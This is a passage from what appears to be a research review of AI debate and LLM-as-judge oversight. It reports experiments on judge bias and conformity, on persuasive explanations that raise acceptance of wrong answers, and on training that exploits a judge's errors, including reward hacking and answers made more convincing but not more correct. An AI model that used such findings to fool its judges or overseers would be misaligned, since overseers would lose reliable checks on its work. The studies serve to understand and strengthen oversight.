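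The result is less secure than one would think from the p-value. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, and the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance in groups of this size. There was no control group that answered twice without hearing an argument, so some of the improvement could come from people who guessed wrong and then guessed again. But guessing again can't explain all of the improvement, because it would also have turned many right answers wrong, and only four people changed from right to wrong. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and had no experts check them.

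Before the debate, people with the false general belief chose the false specific statement 80% of the time, and people with the true one chose it 38% of the time. Afterwards the figures were 56% and 30%. Debate therefore reduced the gap between the two groups from 42 points to 26, but the falsehood still won more often than not among people whose general belief favoured it. (Neither group's improvement was significant on its own after correction for the number of tests.)

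#### Combining human verdicts

Carro and colleagues then sorted judges who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by each judge's confidence gave slightly better results, 45.8% before and 65.3% after. Both gains were significant, but most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting, because individual judges in the debate and group-discussion experiments were already right about 61% of the time on their own.

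Voting also strengthened the majority's belief. After the debate, groups where most members held the true general belief voted correctly 83.3% of the time, compared with 70.2% for single judges who held it. As theory predicts, voting did not correct a falsehood that most judges were already inclined to believe. Groups with a mistaken majority were right 41.7% of the time, no better than single mistaken judges (44.4%).

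Discussing the debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. When judges talked in small groups after the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

### Model judges with assigned beliefs

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges, most of which had already learned the facts. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (p = 0.068). The other three proprietary models showed no significant change. Three small open models all became less accurate, and the worst of them, Gemma-3-4B, dropped from 72% to 48%.

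The researchers instructed model judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table shows how often each kind of judge chose the true specific statement before and after debate, with human judges for comparison.

| Judge | True general belief | False general belief |
|---|---|---|
| People | 62% → 70% | 20% → 44% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
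| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |

When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 judged from a mistaken belief, hearing the truth defended made them slightly less accurate. If this reflects how such models handle beliefs in general, debate can strengthen a biased judge's false belief by providing more material to justify it. But each model was instructed to answer from its assigned perspective and also to change its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept choosing the falsehood may just have been playing its part. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched their human judges, including views on COVID-19, it reached 78.5% accuracy in debates, compared with the humans' 70.1%. The way an experimenter induces a belief evidently makes a large difference.

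#### When one judge disagrees with the panel

Carro and colleagues also tested whether model judges favor the true answer after discussing a debate among themselves. They put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, giving two of them one belief and the third the opposite belief. Each copy read the debate and answered, then exchanged views with the others for three rounds and answered again. The copies did not have to agree. Other panels had seven judges, split four to three. To make some panels diverse, the researchers mixed five models and gave each judge a demographic persona.

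The next table shows how often judges in the minority gave up their answer.

| Panel | Correct minority judges | Mistaken minority judges |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, then, a lone correct judge gave way more often than a lone mistaken one. This is the opposite of the "truth wins" pattern in human groups. (The paper also gives figures of 29.3% and 21.1% for panels of three copies, apparently from a different way of counting.)

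Chance could explain this difference (p = 0.14 for the three-copy panels, or 0.55 after correction for the number of tests). When the analysis adjusted for the judges' confidence, correct judges had about twice the odds of giving way (p = 0.028 before correction, 0.22 after). The reversal in diverse panels was significant with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21 after correction).

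Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may have been more persuasive, or that mistaken judges may have held their assigned belief more strongly even though the instructions had the same form. The mistaken minority judges reported slightly lower confidence than the correct ones (78.7 against 81.5), but this is only weak evidence against the second explanation, because a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to how persistently it will follow an instruction. It is also unclear why diversity helped, because the diverse panels differed from the others in both their models and their personas.

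The evidence for conformity is stronger. In the three-copy panels, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2%. Requiring the panel to agree raised the minority figure to 53.8%. Accuracy then fell from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels where most judges had the true belief, and stayed at about 8% in panels where most were mistaken. The scoring rule could account for much of that fall, because the researchers counted a panel that could not agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, and only 20 panels with a correct majority went from right to wrong.

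### Debaters who believe what they say

The debaters' own beliefs matter too. In an earlier paper, *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues measured which position each model favoured on subjective questions, then had the models debate them. Models were more persuasive when they defended the position they already held.

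Because those questions had no correct answers, the result separates the effect of sincerity from the effect of truth, which most debate experiments do not. It fits the earlier evidence that models lie poorly when told to, which gives the true answer an advantage when the model knows it. On questions the model gets wrong, where people most need oversight to work, the same effect would favour the false answer, since the debater defending it would believe it and the opponent would be arguing against its own belief.

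In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to its assigned general view. They were concerned that two models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position and merely word it differently.

### Changing the style and keeping the accusation

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the quiz experiments, directly tested the effect of argument style in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and 369 people each read one debate and decided who was guilty. In most debates, one side used one of four styles designed to exploit a known bias in human judgment through framing, length, technical vocabulary or faulty reasoning. Each style supported the true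 accusation in some debates and the false one in others.

The side that accused its suspect first won 66.9% of the time when it used one of these styles and 49.7% of the time when its opponent did. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the estimated advantage of using one of the styles (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

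Several features of the design affect how far one can trust the 8.6 points:

- The researchers screened the debates on six language models. They kept a styled debate only if it moved at least one model towards the side with the style and moved none away, and otherwise they generated it again. An unscreened set would probably have a smaller effect, although a debater trained to win would in effect do its own screening.
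- They rewrote only the styled side's speeches and left the opponent's as they were. The opponent therefore never had a chance to point out the trick, which is the main protection that debate is supposed to offer.
- The style that relied on length also added a supporting reason, so it changed the content as well as the delivery. It had the largest estimated effect.
- Only four of the debates had no special style. Of the 72 people who judged one of these, 70.8% sided with the first speaker, slightly more than when that speaker used a style. Compared with these plain debates, only the second side gained from the styles. This may be chance, but it means that the evidence comes mainly from comparing styled debates with each other.

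Few people noticed the style. Of those who judged a styled debate, 55% reported biased argument, but so did 49% of those who judged a plain one. The 88 people who correctly named the styled side had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising the style may have led people to discount the argument. But the question came after the verdict, so people may instead have been quicker to see bias in a side they had just rejected. Those who identified the styled side were no better at finding the culprit.

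#### Speaking order or an easier suspect

The researchers also found a larger effect that they had not set out to test. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order and say that their balanced design prevents confounding. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the effect of order can't be separated from differences between the stories.

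| Story | Who spoke first | Readers who blamed the culprit / the innocent rival | Judges who chose the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | Culprit's accuser | 1,463 / 289 | 72% |
| Diamond necklace | Culprit's accuser | 1,040 / 913 | 66% |
| Stolen trophy | Rival's accuser | 1,161 / 190 | 51% |
| Missing briefcase | Rival's accuser | 830 / 594 | 29% |

The last column covers the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The third column gives votes from a website where readers of the full stories guess the culprit. As the rival, the researchers chose the innocent suspect with the most "guilty" votes after subtracting "innocent" ones. Each false accusation was therefore the most tempting one available for its story, but some were far more tempting than others.

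The votes give some support to a real order effect. Readers found the culprit about as easily in the second pair of stories as in the first, yet debate judges did much worse on the second pair. But the judges saw only what the debaters chose to mention, and a suspect who looks innocent in the full story may be easy to accuse in a short speech. Four stories are too few to tell whether the order or the stories themselves made the judges do worse.

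Other experiments have given conflicting results about whether it is better to argue first or second. Carro and colleagues presented each debate in both orders, which isolates the effect of order, and found that their small open models strongly favoured the argument they read first. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 had no such preference. In their 2025 paper, where the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying, the second debater had the advantage.

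#### An accusation that was easy to make

The necklace story shows how a particular falsehood can appeal to judges. The innocent suspect was a colonel whose baggy suit had large pockets, so he could have hidden the necklace. The evidence against the real thief was the marks her pointed heels left in the carpet. Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, while the other judges were right in 4 of 16. Many of the judges who were wrong reasoned from the colonel's pockets.

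The claim that someone had the opportunity to commit a crime is easy to make and hard to refute, because it is often true of innocent people too. Across all four stories, judges who relied mainly on opportunity were right 41% of the time. Relying on physical evidence did not always help. In the quarterback story, judges who relied on it were right 63% of the time, compared with 76% for the others.

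### Claim, judge or delivery

The judge's beliefs have the largest effect of the three possible sources of a falsehood's advantage in these experiments. A wrong answer gained 30 points in the COVID-19 consultancies if the judge already believed it, and 26 points after the debates about science and technology if it fitted the judge's general picture. These figures may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions or other differences between the judges, because researchers can't randomly assign long-held beliefs to people. They can assign beliefs to models, and the effect is then often much larger, but it is hard to tell an assigned belief from an instruction.

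Delivery had a smaller effect, about nine points, even with styles that had passed a screening and an opponent who could not respond to them. It also helped true answers as much as false ones. Style favors false answers only if the dishonest side uses it more, or if the honest side needs it less and so never learns to use it. Invented evidence, by contrast, mainly helps the side that lacks real evidence, as the conspiracy experiments showed.

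The effect of the claim itself is the hardest to assess. Accuracy in the detective debates ranged from 29% to 72% across stories, a wider range than belief or style produced, but the stories also differed in speaking order and in how much evidence the debaters could use. A clear answer would require testing the same falsehoods on judges who do and don't find them believable, in plain and styled versions and in both speaking orders. None of these studies did all of that. Until one does, a falsehood that keeps winning may be winning because of who judges it, and the easiest way to check is to replace some judges with people who hold different beliefs.

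## Judges who must accept or reject a single answer

In the detective debates, clearing one suspect meant blaming the other. A judge who sees only one answer at a time can accept every answer, or none. Models that grade other models usually work this way, because a model in training or testing typically gives one answer. If researchers know which answers are correct, they can count the judge's mistakes on correct and wrong answers separately.

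*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the false acceptance rate by itself. If one answer in ten is wrong, a judge who accepts every correct answer and 60% of the wrong ones is still 94% accurate.

### What an explanation does to the verdict

Answers often come with an explanation, which should make them easier to check. Cai and colleagues tested this by changing only the explanation and keeping the image, question and answer the same. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that can lead models to describe things that aren't there. It got 84 right and 96 wrong. The 14 judges saw the image but no reference answer, and rated each answer on a four-step scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

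Three kinds of explanation supported the answer: a plain justification written afterwards, the step-by-step reasoning that produced the answer, and a persuasive rewrite of that reasoning. The two controls were an empty explanation, which mentioned careful examination and key visual elements but gave no specifics, and a mismatched one, taken from another question in the same field.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
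|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 70.1% | 12.6% |
| Empty explanation | 54.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched explanation | 25.5% | 54.0% |

The supporting explanations made judges reject correct answers about 11 percentage points less often and wrong answers 13 points less often. The effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The judges' criterion moved towards acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45, while discriminability, their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, rose by less than 0.1, too little to distinguish from no change.

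In the controls, the empty explanation made judges very slightly stricter, so extra text alone does not explain the shift in the criterion. The mismatched explanation made all 14 judges much stricter with both right and wrong answers, so they were evidently reading the explanations. They seem to have checked whether the explanation supported the answer more than whether the image supported the explanation.

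Rhetoric did not add to this effect. The persuasive rewrites used 41 techniques, from flattery to threats, and the techniques that produced more rhetorical text did not fool judges more often. But the rewriting model had to keep the original evidence and could not invent visual details beyond what the reasoning implied. In the conspiracy experiments, the false side became much less persuasive when it had to be accurate, so a model free to invent evidence might well have fooled judges more often here too.

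Explanations also changed verdicts that had looked secure. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" with no explanation once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added explanation was empty. Judges can evidently be misled even when they know the right answer. On a separate set of 70 easy questions, which they could answer about 93% correctly themselves, they rejected 84% of the planted wrong answers, but only 77% when a persuasive explanation came with the answer.

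Justifications helped some false answers more than others. With plain justifications, the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 21 points on pictures that invite hallucination, but by only 8 or 9 points on charts and medical images. The rejection rate for correct answers fell by similar amounts in all three fields (9 to 12 points), so a general increase in judges' willingness to accept answers doesn't explain the difference. It may be especially easy to write a convincing description of something that isn't in the picture. However, there were only 30 wrong answers about the pictures that invite hallucination, and the gap was smaller with persuasive rewrites.

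#### The judges that did not follow the pattern

The eight open models accounted for most of the average effect. When they saw an explanation, their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points, compared with 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

The content of an explanation hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose criterion moved slightly towards rejection by the same amount whether the explanation was plausible or empty. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but this also happened with the empty explanation, so the arguments themselves may not have caused the improvement. On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, Luna did accept more wrong answers with explanations, though only by 4 to 6 points.

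Stronger judges may therefore be less vulnerable. Cai and colleagues also ran the proprietary models with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, so the same models might do better if allowed to reason more. But six open models that reasoned step by step before giving a verdict still rated wrong answers higher when they came with an explanation.

#### Warnings and instructions

Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence additions to the judge's instructions on ten of the judges. Without any addition, these judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers that had no explanation and 24.4% of those that had a persuasive one. Telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised the rejection rate for answers with persuasive explanations from 24.4% to 30.4%, while telling them to work out their own answer first raised it only to 27.5%. With the other three additions, which included warnings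 that the explanation might bias or persuade the judge, the rate was between 24.2% and 25.3%.

The best instruction recovered only six of the 16 lost points, and two Gemma models accounted for about three quarters of that average gain. One of them, Gemma 3-12B, rejected 48.5% of wrong answers with the instruction, up from 25.8%, but it also rejected more correct answers, 24.8% instead of 9.8%. By the usual formula, its d' is 0.64 both with and without the instruction, so the instruction made this judge stricter but no better at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

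### Adding a critic

Nobody contradicted the explanations in those experiments. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps by comparing proposer-critic debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer unopposed. They used five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge. Three pairings worked on 976 programming problems, and two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it matched the target grid exactly.

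The critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two (+1.4 and −0.2). In the three that improved, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while false rejections stayed roughly flat. These points are shares of all answers, and most answers were correct. Dividing by the share that was wrong gives approximate error rates:

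| Debaters / judge | Task | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy → debate | Correct answers rejected, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 49% → 22% | 1% → 0% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 70% → 47% | 4% → 1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 61% → 33% | 5% → 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 42% → 42% | 7% → 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 38% → 43% | 16% → 12% |

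The conversion assumes that the same share of answers was wrong in both formats, which is only roughly true. For the larger Qwen pairing, d' rises from about 1.4 to 2.1, so the critic helped this judge tell right answers from wrong ones. The explanations in Cai and colleagues' experiment did not do this on average.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts in the pairings that improved. In two pairings, Elasky and colleagues tried replacing the critic with a second consultant that argued independently for its own answer, but this did not provide the same benefit.

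#### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions that must both hold. The critic must be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

One of the programming problems asked whether a tree with a given number of nodes could have subtree sizes that add up to a given total. The proposed program treated a total as possible if it was at least the number of nodes, but the smallest possible total is nearly twice that number. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs, found no fault and accepted the program. When a critic pointed to the lower limit, the judge made up a case with three nodes and a total of 3, worked out that the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

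A gpt-oss judge missed a similar opportunity. The critic correctly named zero as an input on which the program failed, but the judge wrote a table incorrectly stating that the program handled zero as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

A review of transcripts suggests that these cases are typical. The three judges that benefited did their own checking in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts reviewed, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figures fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. A critic can apparently make a weak judge less careful, perhaps because the judge relies on the critic's checking. However, a single language model did the review, and no human checked its labels.

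The evidence for the two conditions is thin, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions held in three of the five pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The three successful pairings were also the most capable ones.

The gain from debate also depends on how badly the judge does unaided. In the larger Qwen pairing, a simpler judge prompt halved the gain to 7.3 points, and a judge as strong as the debaters cut it to 3.3. Both changes together left 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Accuracy under debate hardly changed in any of these cases. The gain shrank because the judge got better at assessing answers without a critic.

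#### A judge that began too strict

Opus 4.5 had the opposite bias from the other two judges that benefited. When it saw only the proposer's answer, it rejected about 35% of correct answers and accepted about 41% of wrong ones. When it also saw the proposer's defence, it rejected only 4% of correct answers but accepted 70% of wrong ones. The defence helped it recognise correct solutions to puzzles it could seldom solve itself, but also made wrong solutions more convincing.

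The critic therefore reduced this judge's false acceptances compared with consultancy, but not compared with the bare answer. Relative to the bare answer, the critic's opening statement raised the acceptance of correct answers by 33.3 points and of wrong answers by 8.5 points, which is only about four of the roughly 47 wrong answers. That is a good result for most purposes, but someone who already grades bare answers with a strict judge cannot assume that adding a critic will reduce false acceptances.

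#### Wrong answers that got past both

In the three successful pairings, the judge's overall score under debate was within three points of the critic's. The judge in effect adopted the critic's verdicts, including its mistakes. In the Opus pairing, the critic endorsed about half of the wrong answers.

On the puzzles, at least 89% of the false acceptances reviewed happened because the judge adopted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against it without asking whether the rule was right. Most of the flaws that critics missed had the same cause. On code, judges often ran only the test cases already presented. The false answers that went undetected were thus often consistent with everything presented, and exposing them would have required a rule or a test that nobody had proposed.

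Critics made the opposite mistake, objecting to a correct answer, in at most 1.7% of all cases on puzzles and in 3.0% to 10.7% on code. Elasky and colleagues think the rates differ because a judge can check an invented puzzle rule against several examples, whereas an invented account of what a program does looks plausible to a judge who isn't running it. If so, a false claim of error is easier to defend on code than on puzzles.

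Judges sometimes appear to accept a wrong answer because the benchmark has mislabelled a correct one. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges seemed to accept 90% of wrong answers, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to tests that did not match the task descriptions. One task description specified a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, which makes ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. A judge who accepted a program that returned ten was therefore marked wrong. The researchers then reviewed all 1,140 tasks, and their automated check flagged problems in 57%.

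### How common acceptance bias is

Most other recent measurements also find judges too willing to accept. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if a program draws the intended chart. Many of the open models it tested reached reasonable accuracy by accepting too much. The judge LLaVA-Critic-R1 accepted 98.1% of correct charts but also 90.6% of wrong ones.

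The bias can be extreme when a model checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that on medical image questions, the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. At that ratio, a model that rejects 2% of its correct answers would accept about 53% of its wrong ones. This makes sense, since a model often rates its own wrong answers as plausible.

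Cai and colleagues' tables suggest that the leniency may extend to related models. In a further test, the judges marked answers by Gemini 3 Flash as well as those by GPT-5.4 mini. Without explanations, the shares of wrong answers that they rejected were:

| Judge | GPT-5.4 mini's wrong answers | Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 31% |
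| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 42% |
| Average of four open models | 47% | 49% |

All four GPT and Gemini judges rejected fewer of the wrong answers given by models in their own family. With 96 and 50 wrong answers, most of these differences could individually be due to chance. But the pattern fits the warning in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that using a different model as the judge helps only if its errors differ from those of the model it checks. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) accordingly calculates both error rates separately for each pair of answering and judging models.

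Not all judges are biased toward acceptance, however. *Checking the Checkers* also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical solutions. It accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Researchers made the wrong solutions in that test by corrupting correct ones, and these may be easier to spot than natural mistakes. Opus 4.5 was also strict with bare answers, and the smallest Qwen judge wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected.

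The same model can lean toward accepting answers on one task and rejecting them on another. Phi-4 is one of the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), and roughly 60% to 65% of these judges' errors were acceptances of wrong solutions. That share also depends on how many of the solutions were wrong. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), Phi-4 and a smaller model, Llama 3.2, judged factual claims, including true updates to what the models had learned. Both rejected most of the true updates, even when the prompt included a trusted source and stated that it was correct.

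A simpler explanation is that a model tends to accept whatever agrees with its own view. It would then accept a wrong solution if it would have made the same mistake, and reject a true claim that contradicts something it learned earlier. A general readiness to accept would not produce both results. People showed a similar pattern in the COVID-19 consultancies, where they accepted a falsehood they already believed more often than a truth they had rejected. A judge's false acceptance rate on mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat claims about recent events, whether true or false.

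## What training does to a judge with uneven errors

A judge's false acceptance rate depends on the answers it is given, and training changes those answers. The system learns to produce more of whatever the judge accepts, so the mistakes the judge most often misses become more common. A rate measured before training can therefore be far too low by the end.

### Why the easiest falsehood matters most

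Suppose a judge accepts 65% of correct answers. It accepts 20% of wrong answers that contain an arithmetic slip, 30% of those that misread the question and 70% of those that skip a necessary step. If these three mistakes are equally common, the judge accepts 40% of wrong answers overall. That is 25 percentage points below its acceptance rate for correct answers, so the judge looks safe enough to train on.

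If the system earns one point per acceptance, a correct answer earns 0.65 points on average, and an answer that skips a step earns 0.70. Wrong answers average 0.40, but that doesn't stop the system from learning to make only the mistake that earns the most points.

In a simple model of training, each kind of answer grows in proportion to e^(rs), where r is the judge's acceptance rate for that kind and s is the amount of training. At the start, 40% of answers are correct and each kind of mistake makes up 20%.

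| Training (s) | Correct answers | Answers that skip a step | Answers the judge accepts | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 6 | 57% | 38% | 65% | 65% |
| 20 | 42% | 58% | 68% | 70% |
| 60 | 9% | 91% | 70% | 70% |

The judge's strictness stays the same during training, and its approval of the system's answers keeps rising. Accuracy rises at first, because the slips and misreadings disappear, and then falls. In this model the share of correct answers, p, changes at the rate p(1 − p)(H − F), where H is the share of correct answers the judge accepts and F is the share of false answers it accepts. Accuracy therefore peaks when F rises to equal H, at 65%.

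*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar rule for judges whose errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Training improves the system when H − F is positive and makes it worse when H − F is negative. In this case H − F starts at +0.25, so the rule predicts improvement. But the judge's errors here are uneven, so F rises as the mix of answers changes, and H − F ends at −0.05.

Making skipped steps rarer at the start only delays the problem. If they made up 5% of the initial wrong answers, and slips and misreadings split the rest equally, the false acceptance rate would be 27%, which would make the judge look much better. Skipped steps would still overtake correct answers, but at s = 52 instead of s = 14.

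The outcome would be different if the judge accepted 75% of correct answers, because correct answers would then earn the most reward. It would also be different if the system rarely had a chance to skip a step, as with one-step problems. The outcome therefore depends on how the reward for correct answers compares with the reward for the most highly rewarded false answer the system can produce.

### Planting errors in the judge

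In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this by planting errors in an automatic checker. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a reliable checker, both models went from about 20% correct to about 90%.

Random mistakes by the checker mostly just slowed learning, even when it misjudged half of the correct answers or half of the wrong ones. Systematic rejections also did limited damage. When the checker rejected everything written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

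Accepting near misses was worse. When the checker accepted any answer within a set distance of the true one, its false acceptance rate was close to 100% by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving well below its normal level. The researchers then halved the accepted range, accepting near misses on only one side of the true answer. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially the larger one. The one-sided range probably taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. This is the clearest experimental evidence that a checker with a lower error rate can do more harm, depending on which wrong answers it accepts.

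In other runs the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. With one word, which tended to appear alongside ordinary working, accuracy levelled off at about 64%. With another, which led the model to invent the output of a computer program instead of doing the sum, accuracy fell below 1%. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by comparing the true quality of answers that contain a given pattern with that of the model's other attempts, on average. Patterns that go with bad answers cause collapse if they are common, but tend to die out before the model learns to use them if they are rare.

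A system can only exploit a falsehood it comes across. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore predicts which weaknesses training will exploit by combining how often the system produces a family of bad answers with how often the judge accepts them. If the system produces such answers 4% of the time and the judge accepts 10% of them, about one answer in 250 earns an undeserved reward. Some weaknesses may therefore stay unexploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. According to *Checking the Checkers*, training in that study exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two.

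### Training a model on its own verdicts

A judge can go wrong without planted errors. In 2024, Wen and colleagues showed that training on human ratings can teach models to mislead the people who rate them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites that result and studies a model that learns from its own verdicts.

The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each school mathematics problem and judged them without seeing the official answer. Training then made it favour the answers it had accepted. Zhou had it answer with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left plenty of wrong answers to exploit. After training, the model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

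Zhou then showed the answers to other models that had taken no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

The new wrong answers also fooled larger models and models from other companies, so the weakness was not limited to the model's own judging. But the Llama judge's rate rose by only nine points, so part of the weakness was specific to some judges. A control run that used the same training method but rewarded truly correct answers raised accuracy by three points and left the judge's approval about where it was, which points to the judge's verdicts as the cause.

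The damage depends on how often the system is wrong to begin with. If a is the system's accuracy and R the false rejection rate, the gap between the judge's approval and the truth is

(1 − a)F − aR

This gap can never exceed 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. At 20% accuracy it can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason at length, it was about 84% accurate and the gap was only nine points. A judge's weak spots therefore matter most on questions the system usually gets wrong, which are also where people most need a reliable judge.

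Selection can exploit a judge's errors even without training. When Zhou generated 16 programs per coding problem and kept the one the judge rated highest, the gap between the judge's approval and the programs' real test results grew from 20 points to 59. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

Nor is the outcome certain. In a repeat with a Gemma model, the judge's approval became inflated in three of five runs and not in the other two, though the runs differed only in their random seed. That is what one would expect if a model has to stumble on the right kind of wrong answer first. (Zhou also found that a judge accepts far fewer wrong answers if it has to commit to its own answer first.)

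### How far different judges fall

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used separate judges that stayed fixed during training. Two small Qwen models learned school mathematics from eight judges, in 12 pairings of model and judge. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. The table gives the results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters and began at 33% accuracy.

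| Judge | False acceptance rate at the start | Late in training | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |

Accuracy stayed roughly steady where the false acceptance rate remained below 80% and fell where it went above. This roughly matches the arithmetic, in which correct answers become less common once the judge accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. The match is only approximate because the judges gave graded rewards and may have become more or less willing to accept correct answers during training.

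The rate at the start was only a partial guide. Three judges began at 27% or 28% and ended at 76%, 86% and 89%.

Wang mainly wanted to know whether a judge lasts longer when it is much more capable than the model it judges. In one planned comparison, a judge about six times the size of the half-billion model failed 3.5 times sooner than a judge about five times the size of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. How badly judges ended up was more closely related to how well they initially scored correct answers above wrong ones (a correlation of −0.69) than to their advantage over the model. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and the only judge smaller than its model solved the problems about as well as the model did.

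Training on the true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about five points but left the smaller model's near 32%, with no clear gain. The judges therefore probably caused the smaller model's large declines, but they don't explain its failure to improve.

### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether an opponent can stop this drift. They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. It learned to play both proposer and critic, but only the proposer's first solution matters after training. The researchers trained on the true answers in one comparison run and otherwise used them only to measure progress.

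They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

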